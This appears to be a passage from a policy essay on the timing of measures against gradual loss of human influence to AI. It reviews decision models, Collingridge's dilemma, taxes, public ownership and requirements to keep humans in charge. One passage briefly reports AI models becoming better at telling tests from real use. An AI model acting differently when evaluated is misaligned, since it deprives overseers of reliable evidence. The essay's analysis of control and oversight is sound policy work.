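In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if people can discover harm only by using AI. In that case, they learn nothing by holding back, and faster adoption reveals harms sooner.

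Gans's model has two periods. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if it proves harmful, and the later period counts 90% as much as the earlier one. If people could reverse adoption, they should adopt fully at once as long as the chance of harm was below about 39%. If they couldn't, the limit would fall to about 15%. (The 39% figure uses the model's payoffs; a working version of the paper has a minus sign where those payoffs imply a plus.)

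The same approach shows what a partial trial could achieve in the worked example. Suppose the government permanently delegates a share x of its ministries, the benefits and the loss are proportional to that share, and it has a chance x of discovering a real danger. If it discovers one, it delegates nothing further, and otherwise it delegates everything. The plan is worth

20x + 180 − 80[x² + (1 − x)] = 100 + 100x − 80x²

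This reaches a maximum of about 131 when x is 62.5%, which is better than either delegating everything at once or holding back completely.

A small but informative trial would do better still. If delegating a tenth of the ministries gave an 80% chance of discovering a real danger, the trial would be worth about 160. But these calculations assume that a small trial can do only a small part of the damage. If delegating the first few ministries were enough to start a self-reinforcing loss of human influence, a trial would be much more dangerous.

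A deeper problem is that both models assume people should worry less when nobody has observed harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if people start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive at a rate of 5% a year, ten years without one lower that estimate to 13% and twenty lower it to 8%. That makes sense for a disaster everyone would notice, but relative disempowerment might not hurt, so people could grow more confident as their position got worse. Not seeing a disaster is reassuring only if someone has been checking whether people can still change what institutions do.

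### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. People should keep running it until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk to their lives. With these numbers, they should stop once a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. That value starts at about 6 times a year's consumption and rises as they get richer.

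How long people should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. If each doubling of consumption is as welcome as the last, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its appeal somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 rather than 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Most of the difference between these two results comes from an assumption about what people want, which no evidence about AI would settle.

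Bostrom's 2026 paper adds a cost that the other models mostly leave out, which is that people die while they wait. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, launching increases life expectancy as long as

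(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the extra centuries of life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting may be better than launching immediately, though, because safety research may reduce the risk. Bostrom calculates how long people should wait if they want to maximise their life expectancy.

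| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is zero, but it rises to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before.

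Bostrom also expects safety research to go faster once scientists have the real system to test. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it widely. A pause at that point would do little about a gradual loss of influence that had happened earlier, as companies and governments came to depend on weaker systems.

The larger problem is that his models count early deaths as failure but give no weight to influence, so a comfortable society that people could never steer again would count as a success. People who cared only about their own lives would prefer 1,400 years in such a society to 40 years of life as it is now, unless they valued a year without influence at less than a thirty-fifth of a year today. People who care about self-government or later generations could reasonably reject that comparison.

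Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves the interests of future generations for other work. A reply under the paper's LessWrong version, apparently by Bostrom, says that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct standpoint. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom strongly objects to the paper's conclusion. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65, so concern for people alive today doesn't lead everyone to favour speed.

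The loss from waiting can differ enormously depending on whether it is measured for humanity or for individuals. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs AI risk against other threats to humanity's survival, so the only loss from a year's delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation. If that chance were 0.1% a year, people should wait as long as another year of safety work made success at least 0.1% more likely. In Bostrom's model, the loss comes from people's ordinary chance of dying, which is 2.5% a year, or 25 times as high. Binder still found that accepting a few per cent risk could be rational for humanity, and he warned that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more.

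The deaths that would occur during a delay are a serious argument against stopping all AI development, but a weaker one against keeping people in charge of institutions. A country could use AI to design drugs while still requiring human judges and soldiers. The more closely it limited its restrictions to uses of AI that threaten human influence, the fewer deaths those restrictions would cause.

### Where the calculation breaks down

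The result of the worked example depends heavily on the 10% chance of permanent loss, but nobody knows the real probability. If experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 20%, a government couldn't decide what to do from the calculation alone. At 1%, even a certainty of learning wouldn't justify the delay, while at 20%, a 12.5% chance of learning would be enough. The government could average the estimates, but it would need some reason to trust one expert more than another.

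Regulators may also know less than the companies they regulate. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) propose an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how fast a technology can spread, adjusted as evidence arrives. They prove that it gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what a company is learning or how much the company cares about harm to others. They also show that the regulator would still have good reason to keep to the rule later, so it wouldn't need to bind itself in advance.

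An earlier proposal, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), combines a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on experiments, much as some governments already let companies test products under supervision. Such rules solve only part of the problem, because the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model still needs its own starting estimate of the danger to set its speed limit. The model also treats the spread of technology as irreversible but doesn't consider that restraint might also be hard to undo.

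Very large losses create a different problem, because the decision then depends on a small probability that nobody can estimate accurately enough. Suppose the permanent loss is worth 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, perhaps because it would affect people for thousands of years. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is still 100, and delegating now is worth 120 as before. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, delegating now is worth −780, and a government that could not learn more before deciding would never delegate.

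Infinite values are a worse problem, because if both choices have infinite value, subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Acemoglu and Lensman have to assume that the new technology grows more slowly than people discount the future, since otherwise its benefits could be infinite. Bostrom sets aside unusual possibilities partly because including them might make life expectancy infinite both with and without AGI. A government could avoid the problem by refusing to accept more than a fixed chance of permanent loss, whatever the benefits, but it would have to choose that limit on other grounds.

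Finally, the example assumes that one government's restraint can prevent the loss. But rivals might delegate anyway and expose everyone to the same danger. If they do, holding back is worth only 100, because the government gives up the early benefits and avoids nothing. If the chance of this is c and the government would otherwise learn the truth in time, restraint is worth 180 − 80c, so it is the better choice only if c is below 75%. If falling behind its rivals also reduced the value of restraint by 100, c would have to be below one third.

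An agreement between rivals could solve this problem but might make restraint harder to end. Bostrom thinks competition would probably stop governments from delaying AI indefinitely, whereas an international body with broad control over timing might delay it indefinitely. In the example, an agreement that bound every rival but had a 25% chance of becoming permanent would be worth 135, still more than delegating now. With a 40% chance, it would be worth 108, less than delegating now. An expiry date that countries could extend only by a new vote might therefore matter as much as inspections to catch cheating.

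## Judging whether later action would be better informed or weaker

A government that waits for evidence may lose some of its power to act on it. The option-value calculation left this out by assuming that the government could refuse to delegate just as easily after learning the truth as before. People would probably understand the problem better each year while becoming less able to do anything about it, so the best time to act depends on whether their understanding grows faster than their ability to act declines.

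### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of later control to the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue.

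For example, countries did eventually stop selling leaded petrol for cars, but it took nearly a century. American companies began selling it in 1923, and public health experts soon warned that it was dangerous. For decades, though, the leading authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, whose research the lead and car industries funded, and his findings led to a safety limit that was wrong. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

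But the people who campaigned against lead could still vote, sue and strike. If AI replaced most workers, control would become more expensive as companies and ministries came to depend on the technology, as Collingridge argued, and people would also have less power to demand that control. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how the people affected by a technology could influence decisions when others had far more power, an omission that matters more for AI than it did for leaded petrol.

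Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply. He favoured keeping several options available, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. By this standard, a ministry makes a fairly safe choice if it rents an AI system for one office and keeps its staff, but not if it closes its training college.

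He also described a trap he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, people use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the growth seems to prove the planners right. A health service could fall into a similar trap if it trained fewer doctors because it expected AI to do their work, then needed the AI because it had too few doctors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes the same problem for AI and calls it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

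Bengio and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that evidence will build up on its own. AI models have become better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests less reliable, and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. Researchers also lack methods for detecting whether many small losses of personal autonomy are adding up to something larger, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues call highly speculative. Ten years of waiting could teach people little unless someone collects the right information. How fast people learn is partly a political choice, and China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as incident reporting.

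Suppose a government acting today has a 40% chance of choosing a measure that works and an 80% chance of being able to pass and enforce it. Each year it waits, the first chance rises by 5 percentage points as it learns more, and the second falls as it grows weaker. Its chance of success is the two chances multiplied together.

| Years of waiting | Chance of choosing well | Success if power falls by 4 points a year | Success if power falls by 8 points a year |
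|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 45% | 34% | 32% |
| 3 | 55% | 37% | 31% |
| 6 | 70% | 39% | 22% |
| 10 | 90% | 36% | 0% |

With the slower decline, the government should wait six years. With the faster one, it gains almost nothing by waiting even one year, and after ten years it can no longer act, even though it knows nearly everything.

Waiting another year helps only if knowledge grows by a larger percentage than power falls. Gaining five points of knowledge is a larger proportional improvement at 40% than at 85%, and losing four points of power is a larger proportional loss when little power is left. The case for waiting therefore tends to weaken over time, even if knowledge and power each change by the same number of points every year.

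### Which work gains from waiting

Some kinds of work also lose more value than others when done early. Ord's main reason for delay in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) is "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant problems less clearly than close ones. Someone who spends ten years on a specific danger may discover that another was more serious, or that other people would have solved the first anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

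This applies strongly to detailed rules. Someone drafting a code in 2014 for government use of AI would probably not have planned for chatbots that could write laws. A detailed code for today's hospital software might be out of date before most hospitals had adopted it.

Other work is worth more if people do it early. One kind is what Ord calls "course setting", finding out whether efforts are going in the right direction. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that obedient AI would not be enough to protect human influence, researchers who work only on obedience should find out soon, before they spend their careers on it. Another kind is "self-improvement", building abilities that last. For example, a parliament could hire specialists who can question what AI companies tell it.

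Ord also favours early work that helps a field grow, because an hour of early recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work later. But that later work is worth as much as Ord expects only if the recruits can still achieve something. Suppose a movement to protect human influence grows by 10% a year while each member's leverage falls by 5%. Its total leverage still rises by 4.5% a year. If each member's leverage instead falls by 15%, total leverage falls by 6.5% a year, even though membership is still growing.

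Some tasks also have stages that must be done in order, which is a reason to start early. Ord was least sure about this reason, since the examples he knew from business covered only a couple of years. It is probably more important for political institutions. A constitutional amendment may require an election, a vote in parliament and ratification, in that order, and extra staff can't bring the election forward.

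When Ord wrote in 2014, surveyed experts gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040, which left plenty of time for growth before specific work had to begin. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives an even chance of AI having transformative effects by 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. Specific work that looked premature then may therefore be timely now. He also warns that the uncertainty will probably last until the changes are already happening, when only crude responses will be possible.

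The short end of that range doesn't justify abandoning slow projects, though. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. A five-year project, such as writing an influential book, therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

### Preparing for an early date

Uncertainty about the date gives people another reason to start soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, points out that if a danger arrives early, few people will have had time to work on it, so each extra bit of work will matter more. He compares the value of work on AI that arrives within 20 years (S) with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L):

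v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how useful today's work would turn out to be, and r is the total work people will do on it. Cotton-Barratt assumes each doubling of work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra year of work is worth less when people have already done a lot.

He asked a few colleagues for estimates, and the middle estimates multiply to 3.3 (0.22 × 1.5 × 10). Work on the early case therefore came out about three times as valuable as work on the late case, even though the colleagues thought early AI much less likely than late AI. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, the ratio was 0.66, which favours the late case.

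The individual estimates varied so much that the first model is weak evidence on its own. Using the lowest estimate for each term gives a ratio of about 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that people should take both cases seriously and perhaps do more about the early one. Ord's 2026 forecast puts more than half of the probability within 20 years. That would raise the first term from 0.22 to above 1, which strengthens the case for preparing early.

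Gradual disempowerment complicates the last term, because r should count only work that can still change something. If people in 2060 had little influence, the later case might not receive any more useful work than the early one, however many people worried about it. We would then have less reason to favour the early case over the later one, but more reason to work on both now.

### The case for waiting

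In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer perhaps the best argument against drastic early measures. They expect AI to spread through society much as electricity did. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In slides for a talk on the subject, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

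Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people's jobs to shift to directing and supervising AI. If so, institutions would still need people, and implicit influence would decline slowly or perhaps not at all. Governments could then wait to see which problems appeared without losing the power to deal with them.

They recommend making society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They think drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them giving inequality as an example of a normal technology's harms. A law that allowed only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI could increase inequality and give those companies more power over everyone else.

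Early rules can also be hard to remove. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament kept the low speed limits and the walking escort for light vehicles until 1896. Bengio and colleagues mention a recent rule that may age just as badly. Some governments decide which AI models to regulate by how much computing power developers used to train them, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions.

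The strongest reason to wait may be that AI could help. If AI systems become much better at research, they might design constitutional safeguards or find flaws in a proposed law far faster than people can today. A few thousand AI systems capable of competent research could outnumber everyone now working on how to protect human influence, and Anthropic already runs about ten times that many agents on one internal platform. Work that takes a human team five years might take AI a few weeks, so having people do it now could waste their effort.

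This is a strong case for postponing detailed rules, but not for doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to protect the free press and fair labour markets now, because these help society cope with many kinds of shock. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones, and gradual disempowerment is a very diffuse risk. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws about harms from current AI, such as job losses.

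The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. If institutions adapt faster than AI spreads, people can correct mistakes as they find them. The evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But asking a chatbot for a recipe changes much less than rebuilding a ministry around AI, which is the kind of change Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

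Institutions might be slower still. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience depends on getting better at ordinary policymaking, and they describe the US federal government as sclerotic. If policymaking doesn't improve, a strategy of reacting quickly to problems could fail even if AI spreads at the speed they expect.

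### Whether better advice would still be useful

Good advice helps only people who can act on it. An AI lawyer might find the perfect legal argument against a company's plan to automate a port, but the dockers would still need a court whose orders the company obeyed. An AI strategist could tell a union how to win a strike in 2026 but find no way to win the same strike in 2040 if the employer no longer needed the workers.

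AI research would also speed up some parts of a solution more than others. It could quickly produce a hundred draft constitutions, but voters would still need time to understand and trust one of them. People may disagree about how much comfort they would give up for self-government, and more research won't settle that disagreement.

Developers and governments would probably have the most capable systems before the public, and could use them to keep their advantages. Later advice would strengthen the public relative to these institutions only if the public had good access to it and the institutions did not gain more.

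Relying on AI advice could be part of how people lose influence. People who consult AI about how to protect their influence may gradually adopt its view of what is worth protecting. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both their texts and their opinions moved towards the views it suggested. In another experiment, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

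Mistakes in AI advice could also become harder to spot. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord raised the possibility that people detect fewer mistakes in newer models because the answers are vaguer, rather than more accurate. He would prefer an AI that pointed out the biggest weaknesses in its own argument.

AI advice can still be useful. A government could ask several independently built systems the same question, have its own experts check their reasoning, and sometimes make the decision without AI to see whether the result differs. It would need to keep those experts, so waiting for better advice is safest for a government that maintains its ability to judge that advice while it waits.

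### Whether people's leverage is declining

Later action may be weaker because any protection depends on those who already hold power. Legislators have to pass it, officials have to enforce it and companies have to obey it. If the public's implicit influence over them declines, the same public demand will achieve less each year, while the companies that profit from AI will have more money to spend on opposing protections.

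Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote because they feared revolution. The elites could have promised to spend more on the poor, but nobody would have trusted them to keep the promise after the danger had passed. The vote was more convincing because it gave people lasting power. If this explanation is right, people should use leverage that may be temporary to win powers that will outlast it.

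Later action could be stronger, because people may demand more as the harm becomes visible. Few voters care much today about losing influence to AI, but many would care if they lost their jobs. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord suggests that by 2035 there may be double-digit unemployment and very strong public feeling about AI, which could allow regulation that politicians would not consider now. People who had campaigned too early might also have lost credibility by then, after years of warning of a disaster that had not yet come.

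Political pressure depends on how many people want action and how much leverage each of them has. Suppose the share of people demanding protection doubles from 30% to 60%. If each person's leverage has fallen by 30%, total pressure rises by 40%, but if it has fallen by 60%, total pressure drops by 20%. When demand doubles, waiting increases total pressure only if each person keeps more than half of their leverage.

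The Great Depression shows that people can win protections even when their labour is in little demand. In 1935, when roughly one in five American workers was unemployed and employers could easily replace strikers, Congress created Social Security and passed a law protecting trade unions. Politicians still needed workers' votes. But visible harm can also make people demand action without demanding more influence for themselves. In Germany, unemployment reached about 30% in 1932, and the Nazis became the largest party. Within months of taking power, they had destroyed the independent unions.

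Governments in the 1930s still needed soldiers, taxpayers and, before long, factory workers. The American example is therefore good evidence that votes can make up for weak bargaining power at work, but it doesn't show that votes would be enough if governments needed nothing else from people.

Whether later action would be stronger or weaker could depend on how people lose influence. If AI caused mass unemployment while armies and police forces still depended on people, public demand for action might rise much faster than the public's leverage fell, and action in ten years could be stronger than action now. If people stayed comfortable, as in relative disempowerment, waiting for public anger would be a serious mistake, because it might come too late or not at all.

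Researchers could test whether public influence is declining by taking proposals to limit AI that have the support of, say, 60% of the public and recording what share become law within two years. If that share fell as automation advanced, the same level of support would be less likely to produce a law. Lobbying or a change in the governing party could also explain the fall, so researchers would need to compare these proposals with equally popular ones on subjects that have little to do with AI.

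### Whether resources do more now or later

Philosophers and economists have argued about the same choice on a much larger scale. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), MacAskill asks whether people today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measures a period's influence by how much good a given amount of money or effort could do if spent directly then, rather than saved for later.

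MacAskill doubts that this century is the most influential for two reasons. First, the claim is very unlikely before considering any specific evidence, because there may be a huge number of people still to come. If civilisation lasted another 10,000 centuries and each was equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it was this one would be about 1 in 10,000, and raising that to 50% would take extremely strong evidence. Second, he thinks people have become better able to shape the future as they have learned more, and he expects this to continue. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help people living today would have had little idea how to do it.

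Treating every century as equally likely to be decisive is questionable, though. If events this century permanently fixed much of the future, people in later centuries would have little left to influence, so early centuries are more likely to be decisive. MacAskill accepts that the present would be unusually influential if values were about to become locked in. He has more recently estimated that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century. If so, later generations would still have a lot to decide, but this century would also look exceptional.

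The case for acting early against gradual disempowerment requires only that people have more power to protect their influence now than they will in twenty or thirty years. This is a much weaker claim than the one MacAskill rejects, that this century is the most influential in all of history. People's ability to shape the future has long been rising, but that is weak evidence that they will have more power later, because the worry is that AI could end the rise.

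The economist Philip Trammell argues for patience in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (2021). Most people want benefits sooner, so they pay interest to those who are willing to wait. A donor who cares equally about people at all times can therefore invest now and give away much more later. In the simplest version of Trammell's model, patient donors leave all early spending to impatient ones.

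At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $11.5 million in fifty years. But if each dollar became 5% less effective at protecting human influence every year, the larger sum would achieve about 12% less than $1 million could at the start. A fund invested in AI companies might earn enough to reverse this if AI made the economy grow much faster. Money could therefore keep its influence for longer than labour, as long as courts still protected the fund's property and its managers remained loyal to its purpose.

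A fund could also wait for a warning sign and then spend everything at once. This would work for paying lawyers or buying advertisements, but much less well for replacing judges, auditors or tax officials who knew how to do their jobs without AI, because replacements take years to train.

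## Choosing what to do first

A government that has decided to act early still can't do everything at once. It has only so much money, staff and parliamentary time, and some measures can wait much longer than others. Four tests help to put them in order:

1. Does the measure need long preparation?
2. Will it still be possible later?
3. Can people undo it if it turns out to be a mistake?
4. Does it survive competition from those who do not adopt it?

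A measure should start soon if it takes years to prepare or if people may lose the power to adopt it. Starting soon is fairly safe if people can undo the measure and rivals gain little by ignoring it. If a measure would be hard to undo, a government can draft the law and train the staff without bringing the law into force. If the measure would collapse under competition, the government has to negotiate with rivals first.

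The table applies the tests to eight measures. A token tax would be a charge on the use of AI models, which companies measure and bill in small pieces of text called tokens. An AI-run company would be a legal entity that people own and AI systems manage.

| Measure | Long preparation? | Possible later? | Can people undo it? | Survives competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring people's influence | Some, since trends take years to appear | Yes, but without today's figures for comparison | Easily | Yes |
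| Keeping human decisions in police and armies | Little while the forces are still human | Doubtful after automation | Easily | Well for police, badly for some weapons |
| Requiring practice without AI | Little while experts remain | Harder as they retire | Easily | Well in public offices, badly in a single firm |
| Expiry dates on powers given to AI | Little | Only before the powers become permanent | Easily | Fairly well |
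| Token tax | Several years, to build the audits | Harder as AI companies gain power | Yes | Partly |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Several years | Yes, but probably at a higher price | Yes, by selling | Yes |
| Slowing the most advanced AI | Years, to agree on inspections | Harder as more countries can build it | Depends on the agreement | Badly without rivals' agreement or a large lead |
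| Legal status for AI-run companies | Some | Yes | Hard once they own a lot | Yes |

These are rough judgements, and some answers would differ between countries. They favour starting with human police, practice without AI and expiry dates, which are easy to reverse and depend on people who are still in their jobs. Legal status for AI-run companies can wait, because it would still be possible later and could be very hard to take away.

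### Why limits on AI may not last

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible responses into four groups: measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems so that the economy, the state and culture together serve people.

Measurement should be one of the first steps because nobody can collect the figures afterwards. A government that starts recording in 2032 how often officials overrule AI recommendations will never know how often they did so in 2027.

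Limits could include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting how much AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A company gains more by getting around a limit when that limit sacrifices more value.

Suppose the law requires a person to check every loan that a bank's AI approves. A regulator has a 10% chance of catching a bank that skips the check, and the fine is $20 million. The expected fine is $2 million, which deters a bank that would save $1 million by skipping the check but not one that would save $5 million. As AI improved, skipping the check would save more, so the rule would weaken even if nobody repealed it.

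Limits also work badly if only some countries adopt them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could end up as the ones whose people have the least influence. But even temporary limits can be worth having if people use the time to build something that lasts.

Measures that strengthen people's influence may last longer because they don't always make a country less productive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest making democratic processes faster and more representative, ensuring that people can understand laws and decisions without AI, and giving people AI delegates that bargain for them. A delegate could read a 2,000-page planning proposal for a village and negotiate with the developer's AI at the same speed. The villagers would still depend on whoever built the delegate, so delegates need careful testing before anyone relies on them.

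Aligning whole systems is the least developed idea. Kulveit and colleagues accept that nobody has a convincing picture of how people could keep real influence in a society with very capable AI, or a concrete plan for preventing its loss. That is a good reason to fund the research now, since it may take decades, without postponing simpler measures until it succeeds.

### Keeping people in the police and the army

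In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by saanyaojha, summarizes his proposals as including limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, safeguards on governments' use of AI, and a right for citizens to use AI when they deal with the state.

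A stronger version would require a human officer to decide on every arrest and every use of force, and would protect officers who refuse an unlawful order. This would need little preparation while the police are still human, but could be nearly impossible to introduce once policing is automated and the government no longer depends on human officers. It would also be easy to undo, because a parliament that found human policing too expensive could vote to automate it.

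A country that waited for a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile might lose a war. But its riot police don't compete with other countries' police, so keeping them human wouldn't make the country easier to invade. A sensible first law could therefore allow automated missile defence and require human decisions for any force used against people at home.

The number of people matters as well. If 500 supervisors controlled 100,000 armed drones, a ruler could choose all 500 for their loyalty, which is much harder to do with 100,000 soldiers. A rule that only requires "a human in the loop" would allow this arrangement.

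This law wouldn't stop a government from turning an automated army on its own people. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, suggests safeguards that would not slow an army much: buying military AI from several suppliers, giving more than one branch of government oversight of it, and requiring the AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. These safeguards are weaker than human refusal but more likely to survive an arms race, so a country probably needs both.

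### Requiring people to work without AI

A government could also require people to do some of their work without AI, so that they could take work back from AI if they had to. *The enrichment paradox* tests this in its simulation of skill and delegation, using an AI with a capability of 0.9.

| Share of tasks people must do without AI | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
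| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues recommend the 20% rule, which amounts to one day a week without AI, and point out that it preserves 92% more skill than no rule. But people in the simulation keep very little skill without a rule. They start at about 0.8 and would still lose more than half of that under the 20% rule, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the rule would preserve most of people's capability. Only the 40% rule keeps average skill above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

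If half the people did 40% of their work without AI and the other half followed no rule, average skill would be about 0.34, compared with 0.305 if everyone did 20%. The half who practised would also remain fairly competent. This estimate assumes that the two groups don't influence each other, but people in the simulation copy one another. Still, a tax office that wanted to be able to recover might do better to keep a well-practised team than to give every employee a little practice.

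The US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. Competition would make such practice harder for an ordinary firm, since an accountant who worked slowly one day in five could lose clients to one who didn't. A licensing body could solve most of the problem by imposing the same rule on every accountant in the country. Tax offices and courts have no competitors, so they could start at once.

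### Taxing AI and owning it

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, March 2026) proposes adding a percentage tax to the bill for using an AI model. At 10%, $1 of AI use would raise 10 cents. The government of the user's country would collect the money, so a company couldn't escape the tax by moving its data centres.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. But they suggest collecting it only after AI has begun to transform the economy, to avoid discouraging innovation. By then, AI companies would have much more money to spend on getting it repealed. A government could instead start collecting the tax earlier at a rate of 1%. This would raise little, but it would give the government trained auditors, working rules and beneficiaries who would defend the tax.

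Auditing is the hard part, because a company could report fewer tokens than its customers used, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to check the number without access to the model. Irwin and colleagues suggest charging a standard rate for each type of model when the count is in doubt, and inspecting the model itself as a last resort. A firm that ran its own model on its own computers might avoid the tax altogether. Powerful countries could also resist, as the US did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together would be harder to intimidate.

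The tax would do little to keep people's work in demand. It would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt, and an insurer that replaced all its claims staff with AI might pay nothing. The exemption protects investment, but it makes the tax a way to raise money rather than to preserve implicit influence. The tax could even shift the burden of preserving that influence onto the state, which might come to depend on AI revenue as oil states depend on oil.

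Irwin and colleagues also mention AI sovereign wealth funds, through which governments would own part of the industry. A fund could buy shares before AI companies made up most of the economy. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A fund with $8 billion could have bought about a tenth of the shares on sale. However, the price may already reflect investors' hopes, so the fund could lose money. It would also have to compete with schools and hospitals for funding.

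Whether public ownership protects people depends on who controls the income and the votes. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could, because the constitution protects the fund but doesn't guarantee the dividend. To give its citizens a secure income from AI, a country would need to guarantee the payment as well as the fund.

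It could go further and give every citizen shares with voting rights. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. Shares that people could vote with but not sell would avoid this, though investors might value the company less.

### Putting time limits on big decisions

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill recommends making major new laws and institutions temporary, so that they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because no generation has the right to bind the next. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect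 four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

To preserve human influence, a parliament could let AI decide benefit claims for five years, after which the power would return to human officials unless parliament voted to extend the arrangement. This would need little preparation, but the benefits office would have to keep enough officials who could do the work. Otherwise parliament would have to extend the AI's power whether it wanted to or not.

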